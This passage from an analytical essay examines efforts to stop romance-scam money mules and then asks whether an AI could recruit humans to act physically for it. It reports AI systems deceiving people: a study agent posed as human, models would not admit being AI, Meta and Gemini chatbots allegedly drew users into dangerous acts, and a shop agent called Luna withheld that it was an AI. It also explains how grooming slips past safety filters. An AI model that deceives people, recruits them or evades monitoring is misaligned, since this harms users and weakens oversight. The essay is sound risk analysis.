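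| | Stopped in the three months after the letter, 2014–15 | Still stopped at later monitoring, 2014–15 | Still stopped at later monitoring, 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 78% | 72% | 64% |
| Second letter | 62% | 50% | 42% |

These results come from WA ScamNet's *2015 Scams Review*. If the first two columns cover the same people, about one in 13 of those who stopped after a first letter started sending money again, compared with nearly one in five of those who stopped after a second. People who are harder to persuade also seem more likely to relapse.

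Some recipients reduce their payments but don't stop. An earlier evaluation compared payments in the three months before and after each letter and found that 14% of people paid less after a first letter and 33% after a second, according to The Conversation's *How to tackle cyber crime before people even know they're a victim*.

Neither evaluation reports a comparison group. Police selected people who had recently been sending money, and some of them would soon have stopped anyway because they ran out of money or lost touch with the scammer. The Australian consumer regulator ran a similar project in two other parts of the country and found that about 60% of people stopped sending money, but it reported no comparison group either. Its scam service, Scamwatch, cautioned at the time that it was difficult to draw firm conclusions.

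Officials also cited a 55% fall in the losses Western Australians reported from relationship scams between 2014 and 2015. But losses from technology scams such as phishing fell by 58% over the same period, and letters about transfers to West Africa are very unlikely to have caused that drop.

The criminologist Cassandra Cross strongly supports Project Sunbird but sees a problem with its figures. She notes in *Fraudsters change tactics as a crackdown cuts some losses* (Cross, 2016) that the project tracked transfers to only five countries, while scammers were asking for money through other countries, prepaid cards and Australian bank accounts. Many of the victims she had interviewed were told to pay into an Australian account, and those who knew the risks of sending money overseas found this reassuring. The accounts often belonged to unsuspecting mules.

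A victim whom Project Sunbird counted as having stopped sending money might instead have started paying a mule in Perth. Warning people about foreign transfers could increase demand for local mules, though nobody seems to have measured this.

Researchers could measure the letters' effect by sending them to a random half of suspected victims first and to the rest three months later. But the delay could do serious harm. Two recipients told police they had been on the verge of suicide before their letters arrived.

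### Visits, banks and families

Western Australian detectives also visited suspected victims at home. According to SBS's *Broome scam victims 'need convincing'*, they planned to see 20 people in Broome who had already received letters. WA ScamNet's *Project Sunbird Media Statement* announced visits to more than 20 others in Kalgoorlie-Boulder. Both were published before the visits, so neither gives results. Even a count of how many people stopped after a visit would be hard to compare with the results of the letters, because detectives tend to visit people whom the letters failed to persuade.

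Some victims carry on despite measures much stronger than a visit. Gerardus Jorissen, a Western Australian scam victim, sent overseas criminals at least $200,000 that he had raised from other people for a supposed investment. WA ScamNet's *Project Sunbird* reports that in 2013 he gave a court-enforceable undertaking to stop taking such money, then broke it. The state took him to its Supreme Court the following year.

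Unlike others who warn victims, banks can stop a payment even if the customer doesn't believe the warning, but the customer can go elsewhere. KPAX's *Kalispell woman who sent money overseas in money mule scheme sentenced* reports that the Secret Service told Theresa Chabot, a Montana woman, in 2018 that she was acting as a money mule, but she carried on and opened more than 50 accounts, replacing those that banks closed. Prosecutors described her as preying on the elderly, so she may not have been a deceived victim.

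A bank's questions work only if the customer answers honestly. When a bank asked Sharon Dolisi, the lottery scam mule, about cash withdrawals totaling $64,500, she said she bought and sold gold, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Missouri Woman Sentenced to 3 Years of Probation*. There seems to be no controlled test of whether bank holds, bank questions or police visits stop people from acting as mules.

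The evidence on families is anecdotal. Relatives usually know the victim best, but victims may avoid or lie to the people close to them. Booth avoided the friends who warned her, and Stemberger told his wife he was going to Chicago when he was flying to South America. Berry urges families to keep trying and to bring in the police if necessary. She also recalled a victim who told officers she knew all about such frauds, shared links to *Dr. Phil* episodes about them, and then "ripped off her family members."

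Some victims still believe the scammers even after they are imprisoned. Law enforcement had warned Primo Hufana, an 82-year-old Californian, years before Spanish police found cocaine in his suitcase. From his cell he still asks his daughter to put the court in touch with the "bank employees" who recruited him, so they can explain the mistake.

### Should agents have warned the travelers?

On his inheritance trip, Stemberger went to São Paulo, where he collected what he thought were gifts for officials. In 2019, police in Madrid found more than five pounds of cocaine sewn into jackets in his luggage. A Spanish court sentenced him to seven and a half years in prison.

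Government correspondence seen by the Times suggested that American authorities knew about his plans before he left and passed information to foreign police through Operation Cocoon. His family said that nobody from law enforcement had contacted him, although he had made a similar trip nine months earlier. His son, Vic, was certain that his father would have dropped the plan if an official had come to the house. Virginia's senators, Tim Kaine and Mark Warner, wrote to the Department of Homeland Security that they were concerned the operation had led to Americans being jailed abroad when they did not know what they were carrying.

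John Eisert of Homeland Security Investigations declined to discuss Stemberger's case. He said older people were not the agency's target, and that intercepting someone before they traveled was "the first priority" whenever agents had the information. Agents who find evidence that a traveler is unwitting are supposed to warn them before they board. Eisert said such people are hard to identify in time, and that some ignore the warning. The agency could not tell the Times how many older Americans it had warned.

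Other families' experience suggests that Vic Stemberger's certainty may be too strong, though it is understandable. His father had exchanged more than 160 emails with the scammers over a year, and they had already talked him out of his own suspicions. The agency also has reason to be cautious because, as Senator Collins acknowledged, it may not know whether a traveler is a victim or a willing smuggler. Warning a willing smuggler could alert the traffickers. If a deceived traveler ignored the warning, a court might later treat the warning as proof that the traveler knew about the smuggling.

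A warning might fail, but that is a weak reason not to give one. Eisert said victims ignored warnings only occasionally. If so, most of the people agents warned listened, and a visit to Stemberger would probably have been worth the risk.

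## Could an AI get people to act for it this way?

Laura Kowal never met Frank Borg, and Maria Exposto never met Captain Smith. Everything that persuaded them came over a screen or a telephone line, and AI systems can now write such messages and hold such calls. This bears on a common objection to fears about AI, which is that a program without a body could do little harm in the physical world. One reply is that it could get people to act for it. Written out, the argument has five premises:

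1. An AI pursuing ends of its own may need physical acts that it cannot perform.
2. Messages alone can lead people to perform such acts.
3. An AI can conduct those messages.
4. The acts it could obtain in this way would be useful to it.
5. The helpers would be reliable, and would go unnoticed for long enough.

"Ends of its own" means goals nobody asked the system to pursue. The argument depends on all five premises, and romance scams offer evidence on only some of them.

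### Who makes the argument

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, makes a broader version of this argument in the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason," people keep building AI systems that coordinate against humanity. He considers whether such systems could win, leaving aside whether they would do this. The systems he imagines are no smarter than skilled human workers, but he estimates that the computing power used to train the first one could then run several hundred million copies for about a year.

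Karnofsky suggests that these systems, which would have no bodies, could recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy property where the AIs could operate safely. The authorities might have great trouble detecting what the property was for, because it would officially belong to a person. Scammers use mules for much the same reason, since the bank sees a genuine customer's name on the account.

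Karnofsky calls his scenarios speculative, and recruiting people is only one of several routes he describes. AIs might also hide their activity on a company's own servers, or operate robots by remote control. Most of his argument would still hold if romance scams, one of his examples, turned out to be a poor model.

Newer warnings are mostly about AI paying people rather than deceiving them. In February 2026 Semafor reported on RentAHuman, a website where AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) can hire people, and noted that safety activists had often warned that agents could become dangerous by paying humans to work for them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied the same website in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. They argue that security experts should now consider what an agent can pay a person to do, as well as what it can do itself. They also point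 out that workers see a task's description but not its purpose, so even a paid helper may be an unwitting accomplice.

### Bodies and names

Robots can already do some of the physical work, especially in factories, and language models like those behind chatbots can plan a robot's actions.

An AI's need for people to do physical tasks is therefore shrinking, but it remains because a stranger's front door is far less predictable than a production line. If an errand had ten steps and a robot completed each one 95% of the time, it would finish the whole errand only about three times in five. A robot also has an owner, who would probably notice if it left the building.

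But mules mainly supply things that no robot has, however skillful its hands. Carol, the invented bookkeeper who passed on Alan's $50,000, was useful because she was a bank customer with a name, identity documents and an account history. A reshipping mule lends a home address, and a drug courier lends a passport.

The first premise is stronger if it covers acts that require a legal identity as well as those that require a body, because better robots would not remove the need for a legal identity. However, an AI might not have to deceive anyone to meet that need, since a business that uses an AI agent may give it a payment card and let it act in the business's name.

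### How far messages go

Romance scam cases support the second premise well, at least for financial tasks. Glenda Seim moved money for years for a man she had never met, and Kowal set up companies following emailed instructions.

Drug smuggling is different because somebody has to hand over the drugs. Joy's messages could get the pastor to travel from Maine to Lima, but somebody had to put the cocaine in his luggage in person. Somebody also has to collect any cash. An AI working only through messages would need another recruit for each of these jobs, and each extra recruit might fail to turn up or start asking questions.

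The famous cases also make persuasion look easier than it is. Only three of the 22 victims in Huhn's texts knowingly laundered money. All 22 had kept talking to a scammer, so they were not representative of the public.

### *Love, Lies, and Language Models*

The most direct evidence that an AI can conduct the conversation comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of pig butchering, which the researchers call "romance-baiting." Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed five victims and 145 insiders. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

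The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using insiders' accounts, floor plans sketched by trafficking victims, and staffing data confirmed by personnel officers. About 260 of the staff (87%) made first contact with scam victims and built their trust. The other 13% handled the investment fraud itself, management, technology and money laundering. The study's abstract applies the 87% to "scam labor" in general, but one division is not enough evidence for that. Other compounds may well be similar, since insiders consistently said that low-level workers chatted with victims and then handed them to senior staff.

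From late 2024 the interviewers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they spoke to in this period reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in their drafts to improve the tone, translated messages into languages they did not speak, and had the model write replies based on the earlier conversation. Some described small trials in which one worker used a model to chat with several victims at once.

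Nobody described a scam run entirely by a model. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than the model. That obstacle probably won't last if model prices keep falling. Insiders also said that syndicates reserved the final stage for their best people, since one mistake could waste weeks of grooming. They said laundering, which includes managing money mules, was also considered too critical to automate.

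Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could win trust as well as a person. They enrolled 32 volunteers from a university community and its networks, supposedly for a study of how people form relationships online. Ten withdrew, leaving 22. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent built on two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The volunteers thought both were people. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks, but the conversations stayed platonic.

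At the end of the week, the volunteers rated the AI partner higher on a combined measure of trust (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would seldom arise by chance if they trusted both equally). They had also sent it most of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive."

On the seventh day, the AI and the human partner each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers (roughly 10 people) and the human partners persuaded 18% (roughly 4). Because every volunteer received both requests, the strength of this result depends on how many agreed to both. If all four who agreed to the person's request also agreed to the AI's, the gap is unlikely to be luck (p of about 0.03 by the usual exact test for paired answers). If none of them did, it could easily be luck (p of about 0.18). The requests also differed, since the human partners recommended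 a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, which some people may have found more useful.

The human partners were also beginners doing the experiment as part of their normal jobs. The researchers acknowledge that someone who has spent months in a compound, facing violence for a missed quota, might do better. But both models were old by the end of 2026, and newer ones are much more capable. I expect a repeat of the trial would favor the AI at least as strongly.

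It is a long way from installing an app to committing a crime:

| | The volunteers | A romance scam victim asked to move money |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for talking | They had joined a study that required it | They want to |
| Length of contact | Seven days | Often months |
| The request | Try an app | Accept a stranger's money and pass it on |
| What agreeing could cost | A few minutes | Savings, a bank account, possibly a criminal record |
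| Who might object | Probably nobody | A bank, relatives, the police |

The volunteers had good reason to think they would come to no harm in a university study, and some may have assumed the app was part of it. Ethics rules required the request to be harmless, and the researchers warn against reading the 46% as a prediction of financial loss. It is an even less reliable guide to how many people would launder money. The trial is good evidence that a model can win a stranger's trust for a week, but we can infer little from it about what the stranger would then do for the model.

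The deception itself worked well. Some volunteers briefly suspected they were dealing with an AI, but nearly all of them accepted the agent's excuses. In a separate test, the researchers gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same instructions to pose as a person, then repeatedly asked them whether they were AIs, and none admitted it.

Once the volunteers learned that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Many may also have noticed something odd but liked their partner too much to pursue it, much as Jean Booth half knew about Donnie.

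### Two men who acted on a chatbot's messages

Outside the laboratory, at least one person has set off on a journey because a chatbot invited him. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reports that Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, packed a suitcase in March 2025 to visit a friend in New York who was actually Big sis Billie, a Meta chatbot on Facebook Messenger. He had asked several times whether Billie was real, and the chatbot said it was and gave him a street address and a door code. He fell while hurrying to the train in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

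The whole exchange was about a thousand words long, whereas Huhn's three mules had far longer conversations with their scammers. But Wongbandue had suffered a stroke years before, had recently become lost in his own neighborhood and was waiting for a dementia screening, so we can learn little from his case about how easily a chatbot could get a healthy person to act.

Warnings failed to stop him, as they had failed with many romance scam victims. The letters "AI" appeared under Billie's name, and a notice at the top of the chat labeled the messages as AI-generated. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of going, and his wife hid his phone. His son called the police, who said they could not stop him and suggested putting a tracking device in his jacket.

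No one was waiting in New York, and the journey benefited nobody, including the chatbot. The case supports the claim that an AI's messages can get someone to act, but it isn't evidence about whether the act would be useful to the AI.

A lawsuit against Google describes a case closer to the argument. Chow (2026), in *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real*, reports that Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man going through a divorce, began using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel planning. Within weeks he was treating it as a romantic partner. According to the complaint, which his father filed in March 2026, Gemini told him to cut off contact with his father, pushed him to buy guns illegally and sent him on missions, including one to steal a medical mannequin that it claimed was its body.

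On September 29, Gavalas drove to an area near Miami's airport with knives and tactical gear to intercept and destroy a truck. The truck never came, and he went home. He killed himself three days later, and his father alleges that Gemini encouraged him to.

Google told Chow that the conversations were part of a long fantasy role play, and that Gemini had identified itself as an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The complaint alleges that when Gavalas asked whether they were role-playing, Gemini told him they were not. His family also says Gemini took on a persona he never requested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. The full chat logs should show who introduced the story and how often Gemini stepped out of it.

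If the complaint is accurate, a man was ready to commit violence because a chatbot told him to, after about six weeks of conversation. Part of the supposed aim was to get the chatbot a body. This would be alarming, and it would support the second and third premises more strongly than the app experiment does.

Stories about captive machines longing for freedom are common in fiction, and a model that was only continuing such a story could have produced the same messages, so they don't show that Gemini wanted a body. The missions also failed in a way that real scams do not. Gavalas waited for a truck that never appeared, whereas Kowal sent her money to real bank accounts, even though Frank Borg's company was invented. Even a devoted helper is useful only if the instructions match the world, which they won't if the system makes up facts to suit a story.

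### What the helpers could do

Scammers mostly get romance scam victims to do simple tasks, such as accepting a payment, opening an account, registering a company, receiving a parcel or carrying a bag. In none of the cases did a victim do skilled technical work for the scammer. Karnofsky's scenarios eventually include factories and advanced weapons, and nothing in the history of money mules suggests that a victim could supply those.

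Defenders of the argument can reply that an account or an address may be all an AI needs. Someone with a working bank account can hire engineers, lease a building and order equipment without grooming anyone, because the people providing these things do so as ordinary business. Kowal's companies and accounts were fairly similar to what the human allies Karnofsky describes would provide.

I find this reply partly persuasive. A mule's account stays in the mule's name, and her bank can freeze it at any time. Anything valuable that an AI acquired through her would legally be hers, or her creditors'. Scammers avoid this problem by moving the money out quickly, but an AI that wanted to keep a building could not.

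In every case where investigators found out who was responsible, the organizers were also human. Somebody wired the pastor more money when he ran out, somebody collected the cash, and somebody eventually spent it. The organizers need not be a large gang, since even a lone scammer can go to a bank or meet a courier when messages fail.

Every known chain of mules has had a criminal at the end of it. But this is weak evidence against the argument, because Kowal's case began in 2018, Seim's in 2014 and the pastor's around 2008, when no AI could have held such a conversation.

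### Reliable, and unnoticed for long enough

Grooming can take months or even years, as Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan note, which would rule it out for anything urgent. But slowness is less of a problem for an AI than for a person, because a model does not get bored and many copies can talk to many people at once.

An AI could also make up for a low success rate by holding many conversations. If one conversation in a thousand eventually produced a helper, a hundred thousand conversations would produce a hundred helpers. But if one person in a thousand reported the conversation to somebody, there would also be a hundred reports.

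Romance scammers can keep operating after a hundred reports because they are usually abroad and nobody knows who they are. An AI that runs on a company's computers is easier to catch and stop, because the company may have a record of every conversation and can end them all at once by switching the system off. A system running beyond its developer's control would avoid this, but it would need computing power, and getting that would again require money and an identity.

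Records help only if someone acts on them. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 invented grooming conversations through safety filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The filters flagged some conversations, but every flag was a false alarm, such as a friendly joke that one filter labeled as harassment. Grooming messages look friendly when read one at a time. According to the complaint in the Gavalas case, his messages set off 38 internal flags at Google for sensitive content, and Google never restricted his account.

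What counts as "long enough" depends on the task. Sharon Dolisi, the lottery scam mule, lost one account within a week, which is plenty of time to pass on a single payment but far too little to keep paying rent on a building. People last longer than their accounts; Dolisi and Seim both carried on for years. An AI would therefore probably lose accounts quickly but keep some of the people who opened them.

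Investigators who trace a payment usually get no further than the mule, which would protect an AI as it protects scammers. Nobody has identified the people behind Frank Borg. But a mule's phone contains the conversation, and an investigator who reads it may find out whether the mule was dealing with a person or an AI.

Deceived helpers are also unreliable for reasons unrelated to their honesty. Exposto volunteered her bags for inspection, Kowal tried to stop, and Seibert gave up his trip when agents warned him. Gangs can tolerate such failures because they have other mules and risk little when one is caught. An AI seeking small favors from thousands of people could tolerate them too, but not an AI whose plan depended on one person doing one thing on a particular day.

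### Paying people openly

An AI might not need to pretend to be in love, since most people will do a lawful job for money. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents cope with running businesses, set up a café where the lead AI agent advertised for a barista, screened resumes, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers (Fortune, 2026).

The company also has a shop in San Francisco, which an agent called Luna manages. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and offered some applicants work after one call of five to 15 minutes. By comparison, Frank Borg took months to get Kowal to open accounts. Luna sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only when an applicant asked. It explained that the shop being AI-run was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing," because this might put off good applicants.

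Luna had human backing throughout. Andon Labs signed the lease, provided $100,000 and a corporate card, and is the legal employer of the staff. It gave Luna the names and accounts that a scammer would have to get from mules. Luna still managed the shop rather badly. It lost track of its own attendance policy while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and it tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the storefront. By September 2026 the shop had not made a profit.

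RentAHuman is a more direct test because anyone's agent can use it. It opened in February 2026 and within two weeks reported 539,000 registered workers. Mehta and Deshkumar collected 303 listings from it that month. A third were posted through software channels rather than the ordinary website, though people can use those channels too. Typical pay was $25 per worker. One account sought someone to make a delivery in Barcelona at an exact time, and an automated system advertised for people to phone a public library and report back. According to Semafor, an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to bring more beer.

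Few of these jobs seem to have led to paid work. Mehta and Deshkumar give conflicting figures for the share of advertised places that workers had filled: 0.8% in one table, but about 2.4% based on their count of 295 filled places out of 12,049. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, did the task, and was neither accepted nor paid. A reporter earned nothing in two days, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

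By May, there was still little sign that many AI agents were hiring people. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 981 listings, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Posters had already canceled more than half. Of the 779 listings that advertised a task for a worker, only 72 had a label identifying the poster as an agent or bot, or as linked to one, and these came from 20 displayed names. Two competing websites were almost empty.

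RentAHuman's labels don't reliably show whether a poster is a person or an AI agent. In the site's data from February, the poster was labelled human in 300 of 303 listings, including every one that had arrived through software. The number of agents using the site could be well above what the labels suggest, or close to zero if people wrote most of the automated listings. On the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, RentAHuman mentions "live deployments" such as an AI-managed laundromat, but these are evidence of ambition more than of demand.

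Many people seem willing to work for an AI, but there seem to be few serious AI employers so far. The average listing in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample attracted about 100 applications or more. One poster offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account on a financial platform, which the researchers call textbook money mule recruitment, and 35 people applied.

This fits what police found in the Netherlands, where most phishing and malware gangs offered people money for the use of their accounts. Romance has advantages when the scammer has no money to spend, or when a paid stranger would refuse the task or might steal what they handle. Otherwise, an AI with a budget would probably do better to advertise for paid help.

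Open hiring is also easier to police. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules and applied them to the 303 listings. The rules caught 51 that the researchers considered abusive and wrongly flagged one. No comparable filter works on a private conversation between two people who seem to be in love. But a marketplace can screen only for what appears in a listing, and a request to photograph a building or phone a library looks harmless whatever its purpose.

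### Recruiting on orders and recruiting unprompted

The evidence is very different for three claims that people often confuse: that criminals use AI to recruit mules, that an AI could recruit them if told to, and that an AI would do so unprompted.

**Criminals very likely use AI to recruit mules.** Scammers use language models every day to write to romance scam victims, and some of those victims become mules. A scammer who already uses ChatGPT to polish romantic messages has no reason to stop when asking about bank accounts. There is little direct evidence, however. Gressel and colleagues asked about investment fraud, not mules, and a person may have written the $150 offer on RentAHuman. Seized conversations from a recent mule case, with proof that a model had drafted them, would confirm the claim.

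**An AI could recruit mules if told to.** The trial shows that a model can win trust on instruction, keep up a false identity for a week and obtain a small favor. Luna's phone interviews show that an agent can find and select people for physical work. Nobody has tested whether an AI can keep a stranger interested when no study requires them to take part, continue for months, and get them to agree to something risky. A model might also refuse to ask for help with an obvious crime, which the trial didn't test because its request was innocent. A criminal could have a person take over for that part, as senior staff already do in the compounds, but then the AI would not be recruiting alone.

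**An AI would recruit people unprompted, for ends of its own.** The evidence for this claim is the weakest. Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter found that Meta's chatbots still often suggested meeting in person. These invitations were unprompted in the sense that no user or employee requested them. But Meta treated romantic overtures as a feature of its chatbots, and its rules did not forbid them to claim to be real or to propose meetings. The invitations look like a product of that design, with no further goal behind them.

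Luna's case is more relevant, because Andon Labs had told the agent to make a profit, and Luna seems to have decided on its own not to say in the advertisements that it was an AI. An agent can evidently mislead people a little during an ordinary assignment. But Luna was still pursuing its owner's goal, in a shop that its owner was watching.

Mehta and Deshkumar list agents with misaligned goals as "partially observed" on RentAHuman. Their examples are the delivery in Barcelona and an account that appeared to be a coding assistant hiring people for parts of its work. Neither seems to have harmed anyone, and the researchers could not rule out that a person was behind either account. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, in a listing that included the words "I need a body." It was openly offering to pay for the sort of thing that Gemini allegedly sent Gavalas to steal,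 though a person could have written the listing as a joke.

Researchers could get better evidence from controlled experiments. They could give an agent an ordinary assignment that it cannot finish without a person's help, let it write to simulated people, and record whether it asks honestly, hides what it is or invents a relationship. They could also vary whether honest requests succeed. If an agent deceived people only after honest requests failed, that would show that deception can arise as a means to a goal someone else gave it. The experiment would support the argument's first premise only if the agent sought help with something nobody had assigned, such as keeping itself running after its operators had decided to shut it down.
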